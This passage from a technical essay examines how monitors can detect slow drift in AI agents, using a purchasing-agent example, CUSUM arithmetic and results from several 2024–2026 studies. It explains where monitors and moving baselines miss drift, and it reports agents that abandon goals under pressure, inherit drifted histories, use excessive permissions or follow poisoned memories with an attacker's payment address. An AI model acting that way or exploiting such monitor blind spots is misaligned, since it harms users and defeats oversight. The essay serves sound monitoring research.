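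The monitor had mixed success on other researchers' data. AFTraj-2K contains 771 failed and 1,111 healthy trajectories that were long enough to use. The monitor ranked the failed trajectories above the healthy ones fairly well (AUROC 0.745), but at a nominal 5% false-alarm budget it caught only 4.8% of the failures. Where nine or more steps remained after the failure began, it caught 51%, compared with 17% for the memoryless monitor. But only 53 of the 771 failed trajectories had that many steps left, and 61% of the 771 ended within three steps of the failure beginning. In ATBench, 604 of the 1,000 safe and unsafe trajectories were long enough to use, and the monitor caught 31% of the unsafe ones among those 604. It caught about half of those in which the agent used excessive permissions, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

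#### A judge and a calculator

Dubey also tested a language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 distinct prompts. It caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. Dubey had assumed rates of 90% and 2% when planning to send only suspicious steps to a judge. In simulation with those assumed rates, the plan recovered 82% of the detections that a judge would make by reading every step. With the measured rates, it recovered 43%, while still using only about 6% as many judge calls as reading every step.

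The judge and the monitor had different weaknesses. The judge caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted material, while the monitor caught all of the corrupted cases in the same collection. The changes of goal in these runs were abrupt, so the judge's perfect score on them is weak evidence that it can detect slow drift.

Where the quantity of interest could be calculated, simple arithmetic did better than the statistical monitor. One of Dubey's checks uses the tools' results to recompute the total the agent reported, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. The purchasing company's ledger is the same kind of check. It can't detect a drifting agent early, but it doesn't need a model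 of healthy behaviour.

### How much the adding up contributes

In another field, Itkin (2026) compared detectors while holding the score fixed. The study, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, examined how soon a monitor can detect that a language model has begun to make things up. The steps are tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. The data were 2,700 generated texts, and human annotators had marked a passage as unsupported in 943 of them. Each detector received 33 measurements per token, and Itkin set every threshold to allow one false alarm per 100 tokens.

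Improving the detector in stages reduced the average delay, counted over the onsets it caught:

| Detector | Delay in tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear score for each token | 30.8 | |
| More flexible score for each token | 17.9 | 12.9 |
| The same flexible score, added up with CUSUM | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| Recurrent network's score, added up with CUSUM | 11.5 | 1.9 |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from a better score for single tokens and about a quarter from adding up the scores. The last reduction was small enough that it could be due to chance. When Itkin repeated the training with five random seeds, adding up the scores still saved 3.4 tokens on average.

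The delays exclude missed onsets, which were the majority. The flexible per-token score caught 40% of onsets and the recurrent network with CUSUM caught 24%, so the network's shorter delays may come partly from catching only the easier ones. Counting each miss as a delay until the end of the text raises the average delays to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm budget was also generous, at one per 100 tokens. A typical text has about 120 tokens, so this allows roughly one false alarm for every sound text.

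Accumulation can contribute more than the quarter it contributes in these data. A hallucinated passage here lasts about 11 tokens, and Itkin estimates that each token supplies 0.78 units of evidence through the network's score, compared with 0.03 on the same scale for an order from the drifting agent. With 25 times as much evidence per step, there is little need to add up many steps. In the purchasing example, at the opposite extreme, the per-step check is 70 times slower than CUSUM even with a perfect score for single orders. In both cases, a running total can't be better than the score it adds up.

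Itkin's results give a second reason not to rely on formulas for the delay. The measurements contain an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, which gives a theoretical minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The score retains only 0.78 of those units, for which the formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. The observed delay was about twice that. The formula ignores the strong correlation between the network's scores at neighbouring tokens. The standard correction for correlation predicts 126 tokens, more than ten times too many, because it describes monitors that run for much longer than the correlation lasts. Operators therefore have to measure a monitor's delay on recorded trajectories.

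Much of the lost evidence is no use to a running total of this sort, because CUSUM responds to changes in the *average* of a score. In Itkin's data, hallucinated tokens differed from sound ones more in how widely the measurements varied than in their averages, and the averages alone accounted for only 0.4 of the 3.5 units. If a purchasing agent's prices became erratic but still averaged the target, the CUSUM of its deviations would likewise keep falling by €1.25 an order. To detect that change, the company would have to add up something else, such as the squared deviations.

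## When the point of comparison moves with the agent

The calculations so far compare each order with a fixed target price. Many monitors have no such target, so their designers compare the agent with its own recent behaviour instead. This *baseline*, the reference from which a monitor measures deviations, can hide drift even from a monitor that adds up evidence well.

### Comparing each order with the one before

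If the agent's average overspend starts at 25 cents and grows by 25 cents with every order, it reaches €100 on the 400th. The expected total overspend passes the €1,000 tolerance at order 89 and reaches about €20,000 by order 400.

A monitor that compares each order with the previous one measures an average change of 25 cents. It would still measure 25 cents at order 4,000, when the agent would be overpaying by €1,000 per order. If the monitor allows one change of that size, it allows any number of them. A monitor that compares each order with the original target measures the full €100 at order 400.

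Adding up the changes doesn't solve the problem, because everything between the first order and the last cancels:

(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (x_n − x_(n−1)) = x_n − x₁.

When each order is compared with the one before it, the sum of the differences shows only how much further over target the latest order is than the first. If an agent overspends by a steady €2.50 per order from the start, that sum averages zero, even while the total overspend climbs to €1,000.

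### How far a moving baseline lags

A smoother baseline averages many recent orders. The company could use the exponentially weighted moving average from the previous section, with weight λ on the newest order, this time as the point of comparison. Let m_t be this average after order *t*. The monitor measures how far each new order lies from the baseline so far, e_t = x_t − m_(t−1). Each order then pulls the baseline towards itself by λe_t. If the agent's deviation grows by g per order, the difference gains g and loses λe_t:

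e_(t+1) = e_t + g − λe_t.

The difference e_t stops growing when λe_t equals g, so it settles at g/λ. With λ = 0.05 and g = €0.25, it comes close to €5 within about 60 orders and stays there. At order 400 the agent is paying €100 too much, but the baseline has risen to about €95.

Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, attributes the lag to the age of the averaged values. Their average age is 1/λ steps, or 20 orders here. The baseline therefore trails a steady rise by 20 orders, or 20 × €0.25 = €5. With a weight of 1, the check compares each order with the one before, and with a weight of 0, the baseline never updates.

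*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for monitoring data streams, distinguishes reference windows that stay fixed until a reset, windows that grow, and windows that slide with the data. The table compares several baselines for the agent whose overspend grows by 25 cents an order. The last column gives the share of that agent's trajectories that a per-step check would catch within 400 orders, with false alarms limited to 1%.

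| Baseline | Average difference at order 400 | Per-step check catches |
|---|---|---|
| Previous order (λ = 1) | €0.25 | 1% |
| Moving average, λ = 0.2 | €1.25 | 2% |
| Moving average, λ = 0.05 | €5 | 7% |
| Moving average, λ = 0.01 | €25 | nearly all |
| Average of all earlier orders | €50 | nearly all |
| Original target (λ = 0) | €100 | nearly all |

Even a check without memory typically flags this agent around order 90 if its baseline is the original target, because single orders eventually become extreme relative to that target. Single orders never become extreme relative to a baseline that follows the agent closely.

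Forecasters regard the lag as a defect. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that simple smoothing "is not very good when there is a trend", and Nau describes a version that also estimates the trend. On a steady rise, that version's lag shrinks to zero and the €5 disappears, so improving the forecast of the agent's next price can make drift harder to detect.

### Adding up the differences

A steady difference of €5 is only half the ordinary scatter of an order, but a running total can detect it. If the company applies the CUSUM from the previous section to these differences, with the same €1.25 allowance and €274 threshold, the alarm comes around order 90, when the agent has overspent by roughly €1,000. A CUSUM that measures from the original target raises the alarm around order 50, when the overspend is about €320. Because a healthy agent's differences from the moving baseline partly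 cancel, the company could lower the threshold for that baseline and get the alarm sooner.

The running total works here because it recovers information that the moving baseline had discarded. Each order moves the baseline by λe_t, so the sum of the differences is

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n = (m_n − m₀) / λ.

With λ = 0.05, the sum is 20 times the distance between the baseline's current position and its starting point.

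This method would almost always miss the original drifting agent, which the fixed-target CUSUM detects after 196 orders. If the agent overspends by a steady €2.50, the baseline rises by €2.50 on average and then stops, so the differences add up to only €50 however long the agent runs. After 14 orders, the average difference is already smaller than the allowance, and the CUSUM has gained about €8 towards its €274 threshold. If the company had calculated the starting baseline from that agent's own early orders, there would be no difference to detect.

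### When the baseline should change

A fixed baseline becomes outdated when the task itself changes. Suppose market prices rise and a healthy agent has to pay €2.50 more per order than the old targets allow. The CUSUM would raise a false alarm after 196 orders on average, and the company would need new targets.

The company can't tell from the deviations alone whether the market or the agent has changed, since either change can produce the same prices. It needs evidence from a source the agent doesn't influence, such as a supplier's price list or a new instruction from the user. An average of the agent's own purchases doesn't qualify, because the agent's overspending raises it.

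Sometimes the original instruction includes a change of goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock-trading firm to minimise emissions until they passed a threshold, and then to maximise profit. A monitor that kept the first goal as its baseline would flag correct behaviour in the second phase. A monitor with the whole instruction could switch baselines at the right moment without relying on the agent's behaviour. In another test, the researchers rewrote the instruction partway through, so a monitor would have needed the new version.

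A monitor can also use both kinds of baseline. *Q-TRACE* (2026) does this to detect attacks on quantum key distribution, a way of exchanging encryption keys by sending light. The equipment drifts slowly even without an attack, which makes attacks harder to detect by comparing new data with measurements from when the system was set up. *Q-TRACE* therefore also compares recent data with the 48 time windows just before it. An attack that builds up over a longer period can evade this moving comparison, so the design keeps the fixed comparison with the setup measurements, which eventually catches such an attack.

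Computing requirements can also affect the choice. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in e-commerce data, used a moving reference on one dataset and a fixed reference on another, and reports that the fixed version needed substantially less computing. Neither version would need much computing for the purchasing company, so it could run both and have someone investigate when only the fixed one raises an alarm. That pattern would suggest slow drift or outdated targets.

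### When the agent's outputs become its inputs

An agent can also use a moving baseline of its own, if it treats the prices it has already paid as normal. A simple equation describes this feedback:

d(t) = ρ·d(t−1) + b.

Here d(t) is the average deviation of order *t*, ρ is the share of the previous deviation that carries over, and b is the new deviation that the agent adds each time. Starting on target with b = €0.25, small differences in ρ lead to very different results:

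| ρ | Deviation at order 100 | Deviation at order 400 | Total after 400 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0.25 | €0.25 | €100 |
| 0.9 | €2.50 | €2.50 | €978 |
| 1 | €25 | €100 | €20,050 |
| 1.01 | €43 | €1,313 | about €123,000 |

When ρ lies between 0 and 1, the deviation settles at b/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.9 that is €2.50, the same as the original drifting agent's overspend, so the total overspend keeps growing even though the deviation no longer changes. When ρ = 1, earlier deviations don't fade, so the deviation grows by 25 cents an order. When ρ is greater than 1, each deviation produces a larger one and the growth accelerates.

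The feedback from an error dies out if ρ is below 1 and the agent makes no new errors. With ρ = 0.9, a single €10 error would be followed by overspends of €9, €8.10 and so on, for a total of €100 including the first €10.

A moving baseline is most misleading when drift has levelled off. With λ = 0.05, the average difference from the baseline falls to zero for ρ = 0.9 and stays at €5 for ρ = 1. For ρ = 1.01, it keeps growing and reaches about €220 at order 400, so even this monitor would detect the drift.

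### Small changes along a chain of models

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on feedback, using models that are now several generations old. The researchers gave a model a text to rephrase, continue or use as inspiration, passed the result to a fresh copy with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Each copy received only the text from the round before, so none could compare its work with the original. The researchers tracked the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

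Results from one round did not predict results over the whole chain well. Reading difficulty could stay about the same after one round and then change dramatically over many. In one comparison, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after the first round, but by the ninth, Llama3-8B was much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results,

final value = I + s × initial value.

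This is the feedback equation with all 50 rounds treated as one step, so s corresponds to ρ⁵⁰. In every combination of model, task and property, the fitted line implied that the text would settle at I/(1 − s). Settling can be very gradual. If s were 0.5, ρ would be about 0.986, and each round would remove only 1.4% of the remaining distance to the final value, which would be hard to notice in any one rewrite.

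The final value depended on the model and the task, and could be far from the text's starting value. Open-ended instructions, such as continuing a text, pulled the text toward that final value more strongly than instructions to rephrase it. An agent with more freedom in how it does a task may therefore move away from its starting point faster, but this experiment measured properties of texts, not departures from a user's goal.

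### Evidence that deviations settle

Dongre and colleagues, whose conversations settled around a steady level of divergence, fitted the same kind of equation from turn to turn by regressing the change in divergence on its current level. Adding 1 to their slope gives ρ. Without reminders of the goal, the implied ρ is 0.04 for GPT-4.1, −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. By these estimates, hardly any of one turn's divergence carried over to the next in the two larger models, while in the smallest, a turn with high divergence tended to be followed by one with low divergence.

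This is evidence against drift that feeds on itself, but each conversation had only eight turns, which provide seven changes. In so short a series, this kind of regression tends to find settling even when a quantity is wandering freely. One of the fits with reminders implies a ρ of −1.44, which taken literally would mean swings that get larger every turn, but noise is a more likely explanation. In these fits, reminders lowered the estimated settling level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

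The baseline is also a problem, because the reference model, GPT-4.1, received the original goal but read the same conversation as the model under test. If the conversation pulled both models in the same direction, the divergence between them would not show it. The study does include some more direct evidence. In one task with a 130-word limit, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 118 words, then 170, then 160, and returned to 125 after a reminder, while GPT-4.1 stayed within the limit throughout. The excess did not keep growing, though the example covers only four turns.

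### Agents that inherit drift

Menon and colleagues tested more directly whether a history of drift affects an agent's later choices. In their trading simulation, the agent had to maximise profit while messages pressed it to favour the environment. GPT-4o-mini gave in over 30 steps, while the newer models, all from 2025, showed essentially no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini for another ten steps, with its drifted history in their input.

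Several models that had resisted the pressure on their own now continued the drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved the portfolio even further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. Models that reason before acting did better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal and then struggled to pursue it, so reasoning protected models less completely here than in the dictionary-sum test described at the start.

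In the equation, the handover starts the new agent at a large d(0). GPT-5.1 brought the deviation back down, so its ρ was well below 1. The models that deviated further are harder to interpret because the pressure continued after the handover. They may have been building on the earlier deviation (a high ρ), responding to the new messages (a high b), or both.

When the handover followed a change of goal, many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought, although their instructions covered the entire budget. A check on new purchases alone would have detected no problem.

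The effect also depended on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to order the queue in an emergency room. When they took over a history that already showed drift under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they also note that the simulations differed in length and in the values at stake.

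### Drift through stored memories

Many agents save notes from past tasks and retrieve them later, so a deviation can outlast the conversation in which it began. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies misleading or malicious memories that change what an agent does, a problem it calls "memory drift". One such memory can cause a sudden failure. If the agent retrieves it repeatedly, the memory can also act like a constant b in the feedback equation, and starting a new conversation doesn't remove it.

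In one example from Pan and colleagues, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. To find the cause, they rewrite one memory at a time to remove the suspected instruction, then rerun the agent from the same point and compare what happens. This is too slow for everyday use, so they train a smaller model to predict the results from what is known before the agent acts. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, and allowing false alarms on 10% of harmless memories, the smaller model caught 55% to 73% of harmful ones on three benchmarks.

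The detector relied on the agent's earlier steps. On one benchmark, its AUROC was 0.94 with the full history, 0.87 without it and 0.71 with the history shuffled. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other two benchmarks. A memory's risk therefore depends partly on what the agent has already done, which a check on the memory's text alone would miss.

But this comparison can miss slow drift because its baseline moves with the agent. Both versions of the rerun start from the same history, so any deviation already in that history affects them equally and cancels out. Pan and colleagues also point out that changing one memory at a time doesn't capture how several act together. If ten memories each made the purchasing agent slightly more likely to choose expensive suppliers, removing any one usually wouldn't change which supplier it chose.

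## Judges that read the agent's earlier steps

A running total needs a number for every step, and nobody has devised one for much of what agents do. A language-model judge needs only text, so showing it the agent's earlier steps and asking whether anything has gone wrong may seem simpler. Because this judge sees earlier steps, the impossibility proof for memoryless checks doesn't rule out its success. Whether it can detect drift depends on which steps it receives and how it uses them.

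### Four kinds of input

A judge can receive the current step alone, a short window of recent steps, the whole trajectory so far, or a compact state, which is a small record that the monitor updates after each step. Two failures of the purchasing agent show how these inputs differ. In one, the agent reads a confidential price list at order 100 and emails it to a supplier at order 300. In the other, it overspends by an average of €2.50 per order over 400 orders.

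| Input | What it shows of the leak | What it shows of the overspending |
|---|---|---|
| Current step | The email, but not where its contents came from | One ordinary price |
| Last five steps | The same | An average overspend of €2.50, with a scatter of €4.50 |
| Whole trajectory | Both steps | All 400 prices, not yet added up |
| State that stores the most sensitive data read | That the agent has read confidential data | Nothing |
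| State that stores the total overspend | Nothing | The total |

A short window can show an abrupt change, such as a price that doubles from one order to the next, but not a slow one, because a price that rises 25 cents per order goes up only €1 across five orders. The whole trajectory contains every trend, but the judge has to find it. A compact state contains only what its designer chose to keep, so the judge can't work out a sum if the state stores only a maximum.

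### The SafetyDrift experiment

Dhodapkar and Pishori compared three of these inputs on the same trajectories. They had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 tasks in a simulated workplace, ten each in data handling, research and communication, system administration, and debugging code. They ran each task five to ten times, producing 357 trajectories averaging 8.3 steps. They built their monitor from 285 of these and tested it on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation.

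The judge, a smaller model called Claude Haiku, classified each action as a violation or not. One version received only the current step, and another also received the three most recent actions. A third method flagged certain tools, such as the one that sends email.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor uses the 60-state memory described earlier. Twelve rules convert each state into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. From the training trajectories, they estimated how often agents at each level move to each of the others in one step. These estimates form a table P, and multiplying *h* copies of P together gives the probabilities for *h* steps ahead. The monitor thus models risk as a *Markov chain*, in which the next level depends only on the current one.

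Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of committing a violation at the next step and a 46% chance within five steps. The five-step probability was 85% in communication tasks but below 5% in system administration and debugging, so the monitor uses a separate table for each category. It raises an alarm when the probability exceeds a threshold.

| Method | Violating trajectories flagged, of 38 | Safe trajectories flagged, of 34 |
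|---|---|---|
| Flagging certain tools | 17 (44.7%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Judge, current step only | 20 (52.6%) | 13 (38.2%) |
| Judge, with three earlier steps | 22 (57.9%) | 16 (47.1%) |
| Markov monitor | 36 (94.7%) | 4 (11.8%) |

The Markov monitor's alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that seeing earlier steps made the judge raise more alarms but didn't make it better at telling safe trajectories from unsafe ones. The evidence is weak, because the earlier steps added only two detections and three false alarms, which could easily be chance. Dhodapkar and Pishori also didn't test a judge that read the whole trajectory.

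### How much the task category explains

The Markov monitor knows the category of each task and how often tasks in that category go wrong. The judges had no such statistics, and the categories differ enormously:

| Category | Trajectories | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

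A rule that ignores everything the agent does and flags every trajectory in the first two categories would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe trajectories (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori don't report this comparison, which is calculated here from the counts they publish.

The category rule probably matches the Markov monitor even more closely on the test set. The test set was selected to preserve the mix of categories and violations, so it should contain about a fifth of each group. The category rule would then catch 36 of the 38 violations and flag 4 of the 34 safe trajectories, the same result as the Markov monitor. The paper doesn't break the test results down by category, so the two methods may not have flagged the same trajectories. Even so, the experiment can't show that following the agent's state improved detection beyond knowing the kind of task. A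 version of the monitor that also used the previous risk level got the same result, as one would expect if detection depended mostly on the category.

The category rule would be useless in practice, since it would stop every communication task before it started. The Markov monitor waits until the agent reaches a riskier level, and that timing may be valuable. To measure the value of the state, researchers would need many tasks of the same kind with a mix of safe and unsafe endings. Data handling was the only kind that came close to meeting this need, and the test set probably contained about four safe examples of it.

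The labels also favour the Markov monitor. The procedure that tracks the monitor's state also labels the trajectories, using fixed rules for 85% of steps and Claude Haiku for the rest. A trajectory counts as a violation when the agent has accessed sensitive data, has used a network tool and takes an action that can't be undone. The rules don't take an email's content into account, so they still count a violation if an agent removes all the personal details from a summary before sending it. A judge that reads the email and rightly passes it is then marked as having missed a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the number of violations in communication tasks.

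The state also does not record the order of events. An agent could email a colleague, later read a customer file, and then permanently delete a temporary file. The agent would meet all three conditions without having sent anything sensitive.

The larger problem for drift is that these violations are forbidden combinations, and repetition alone doesn't bring an agent closer to one. The paper also derives that every agent left running will eventually commit a violation, but this follows from the form of the model. In the model, risk levels for data and tools never fall, and the estimated chance of moving up is above zero at every level, so the chance of reaching the top over unlimited steps is 1. The result would be the same for an agent that moved up once in a million steps.

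### What newer guardrails learn to look for

Newer guardrails usually receive much more of the history, but their training determines how they use it. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check each proposed tool call given the earlier steps. The training trajectories came in matched groups, in which the safe and unsafe versions shared their earlier steps and diverged at one risky action. The researchers discarded any plan without exactly one such action.

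This is a good way to teach a model that the same tool can be used well or badly. To teach it to detect drift, the training data would instead have to pair the same step with different histories. An order €3 over target would appear once after a history that leaves room in the budget and once after one that doesn't, so that only the history could explain the different labels. Zheng and colleagues attribute 47 of the 268 harmful cases that the finished model missed to risks that spread over several steps.

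The model in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reads the complete trajectory just before the agent sends its final reply. However, the paper defines a trajectory as unsafe if and only if at least one step is unsafe. By that definition, 400 orders that are each €2.50 over target are a safe trajectory, so even a perfect judge would pass them. The check also comes too late for the purchasing company, because the agent has already placed the orders.

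Judging once at the end has the advantage of giving the judge only one chance to raise a false alarm. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compared the two approaches on models' written reasoning. A judge that gave a verdict after every step, with any flag counting against the whole text, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on sound and on flawed texts) of 0.614. A judge that read the whole text once scored 0.637. With repeated verdicts, the rate of false alarms depended heavily on the judge. Claude Fable 5 left 97% of the sound texts unflagged, while DeepSeek V4 Flash left only 18%. The step-by-step judge also couldn't see what came later, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated verdicts.

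A judge can also carry forward a small record instead of the whole history. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a guardrail that does this and is small enough to run on a phone. The guardrail reads up to three earlier steps and a written record of what the user authorised, which instructions came from untrusted sources, and which operations the agent has completed.

In one example, the agent finds the right recipient for a payment at step 2 but selects a different one at step 6. By then step 2 has left the three-step window, but the recipient's number is still in the record. The current screen alone can't show which recipient is right, and a guardrail that blocked every payment it couldn't verify would interrupt legitimate tasks. The trained guardrail intercepted 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the underlying model with only a prompt, and premature interventions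 fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. These gains come from the training as a whole, so they don't show how much the record contributed.

The recipient's number is a fact the agent establishes once, like having read a confidential file. The list of completed operations is closer to what detecting drift requires, because it lets the guardrail detect when the agent repeats something the user authorised only once. To catch the purchasing agent, the list would also have to include the amounts, and something would have to add them up.

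### Removing the history

The most direct way to find out whether history helps is to remove it and test the same system on the same data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, did this with a guardrail that carries its state in a recurrent network, as numbers that people can't read. From these, the guardrail estimates both the immediate danger of an action and the risk that danger is approaching. It then smooths the second estimate with a moving average and an average over recent steps. Removing parts of the system gave these results on ASSE-Security, a benchmark they had not used for training:

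| Version | Harmful trajectories caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Without the recurrent model | 100% | 73.7% |
| Without averaging over steps | 70.1% | 10.9% |

Without the recurrent model, the guardrail flagged most of its inputs. This makes the effect of memory hard to judge, since the threshold may have been wrong for the altered system. The effect of averaging is clearer, because the complete version caught 7 points more than the version without averaging, with slightly fewer false alarms.

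Averaging helps pick out a weak signal from noise but, as with the moving average of prices, it can't show that a small excess has become a large total. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which proposes a way to score conversations for attacks, therefore argues for adding up the scores of individual turns. But a total that can only rise would eventually flag any long session, so it needs something like CUSUM's allowance.

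Lin and colleagues' guardrail caught 96.3% of the unsafe trajectories in held-out SafetyDrift data, with 3.7% false alarms. They trained it on other SafetyDrift trajectories, and it reads the task instruction, so it could have learned which kinds of task usually end in a violation.

Updating a memory at every step has another weakness, because the monitor has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by waiting for the complete trajectory. One model condenses it into 16 vectors, and a second rereads the original text with those vectors as a guide. The paper compares this method with MAGE, a guardrail that updates a written memory step by step. As the texts grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety score fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. A running total doesn't require choosing what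 to keep at every step, because its designer has already decided what to add up.

Hong and colleagues also removed the condensed vectors while leaving the full trajectory in the input. Accuracy on one benchmark dropped from 93.4% to 47.9%, about what guessing would achieve. The drop shows that access to the text isn't enough, but its size exaggerates the problem. The second model was frozen except for a small output layer, so removing the vectors also removed most of what the system had learned.

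Judges are sometimes less accurate with an agent's raw history than without it. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a phone agent has completed its task. A Qwen2.5-VL judge given every screenshot and action was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for one given only the final screen. The best results came from extracting the relevant evidence at each step and then judging it all together.

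Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that long histories can also make judges too suspicious of harmless work. They reduced the problem by having one model extract the relevant facts into a ledger and another judge the ledger.

### Adding up a judge's scores

A judge with all 400 prices in its input has the evidence of drift, but it still has to combine the prices to detect it. If the company asks whether the agent did anything unsafe, the judge may look for an outrageous order and find none. The company could ask for the total overspend instead, but a spreadsheet would calculate that more reliably.

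A judge is more useful where no price exists. For example, it could rate how far each code change went beyond the request, and ordinary software could add up the ratings. *CUSP* (2026) describes a way to combine such scores for a robot driving off-road, which scores each camera frame for approaching hazards. The operator first records the scores during a short normal drive. The software subtracts the median of those scores from each new one, divides by a measure of their spread, and feeds the result into a CUSUM. It sets the threshold at the lowest value that the normal drive would cross no more than a permitted number of times per hour.

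For an agent, healthy trajectories would take the place of the normal drive. They should come from the same agent and the same kind of work, because a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026).

The ratings don't have to be perfect, but they have to respond to small deviations. Suppose the purchasing company replaced the prices with a judge's ratings and kept its budget of 40,000 orders between false alarms. Siegmund's approximation gives the average delay for ratings that preserve different shares of the information about drift:

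| Information preserved | Orders before the alarm | Overspend by then |
|---|---|---|
| All | 196 | €490 |
| Half | about 350 | €870 |
| A quarter | about 610 | €1,530 |

The alarm goes off before the total drift reaches the €1,000 tolerance only if the ratings preserve at least about 42% of the information. By the earlier calculation, a judge that only flags orders more than €20 over target preserves 13%. The company should therefore ask for a graded rating that distinguishes an order €2 over target from one €12 over, even though neither order is worth stopping.

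If a running total is combined with a judge that reads the history, the same evidence can be counted twice. Suppose a healthy agent places one order €60 over target, and the judge then rates every later order €5 too high because it has read about that order. With an allowance of €1.25, the total rises by €3.75 an order and passes the €274 threshold after about 57 more orders, although nothing else has gone wrong. The judge should use the history to work out what the user authorised and what the current step should look like, and then rate only the deviation that this step adds.

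## Are real agent failures slow or sudden?

The purchasing agent example was designed to drift. Whether real agents drift seems to depend on the task. When models edit documents, most of the damage comes in sudden jumps, which a per-step check is suited to catching. The code that agents write gets worse more gradually. Experiments on agents that abandon their goals mostly report averages, which can't show whether any one agent changed slowly or suddenly.

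### Documents lose most of their content in jumps

The editing experiment by Laban and colleagues uses a benchmark called DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 kinds of document, from recipes to sheet music. The edits come in pairs, and the second edit should undo the first. In one of these round trips, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merges them back into one file in date order. Software compares the result with the original, so nobody has to write out the correct answer for the split. Each run has ten round trips.

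A program written for each kind of document scores how much of the content survives, from 0 to 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Writing "0.2 kg" instead of "200 g" doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers it a lot.

The average score of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, never fell by more than 3.3 points in one round trip. But in 38% of individual runs, the score dropped by at least 10 points in at least one round trip. Across the 19 models, these large drops made up between 81% and 97% of all the points lost.

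The average falls smoothly because different runs jump at different times. Gemini's large drops cost 19.2 points per run on average. They all occurred in 38.1% of the runs, so each of those runs lost about 50 points this way. Suppose that each affected run lost all 50 points at its first large drop, and that no score ever changed otherwise. The average would then be 100 minus 50 times the share of runs that had jumped so far:

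| Edits | Runs with a large drop so far | Calculated average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5% | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| 6 | 16.4% | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| 10 | 26.6% | 86.7 | 86.6 |
| 14 | 33.9% | 83.1 | 82.2 |
| 20 | 38.1% | 81.0 | 80.9 |

The calculated average stays within a point of the measured average after every round trip, even though none of the imaginary runs in the calculation declines gradually. Real runs are messier, and some probably had several large drops, but a smooth average is not evidence that individual runs decline slowly.

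That leaves little room for drift. Gemini's drops totaled 22.2 points per run, and large drops made up 86.3% of that. Small drops made up the other 3.0 points, or 0.3 points per round trip over ten round trips. Scores also rose at times. The net loss was 19.1 points, so the average run must have regained about 3.1, roughly what it had lost to small drops. Some of those gains may have been partial repairs of large errors, so a slow loss of up to 0.3 points per round trip remains possible. At that rate, a document would take about 33 round trips to lose 10 points.

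Slow loss could become relatively more important as models improve. Drops of less than 10 points added up to between 2.8 and 7.7 points per run in all 19 models, with no clear relation to how good the model was. Losses from large drops ranged from 19.2 points per run in the best model to 93.5 in the worst. If developers eliminated the large drops, the small ones might well remain.

Another test suggests that the models weren't doing a little damage at every edit. GPT 5.4 finished with a score of 87.1 when it repeated the same pair of edits ten times, but 66.9 when it cycled through different pairs. A small, constant bias would have done about as much damage in both conditions.

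#### Would a per-step check catch the jumps?

Suppose a check compared the document with the original after every round trip and raised an alarm at a loss of 10 points. It would catch every large drop as soon as it happened. It would also catch a slow decline once the total loss reached 10 points, because the current document contains all the accumulated damage. The check would need to store only the original.

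In ordinary work this check is hard to build, since edits are supposed to change the document. A large error can also be hard to notice. In the Claude 4.6 models, only about a quarter of the damage came from deleted content, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Laban and colleagues also had GPT 5.4 rate how closely pairs of documents matched. Its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the purpose-built scores, and 0.47 when the two documents were of similar length. A running total wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still lack a good score for each step.

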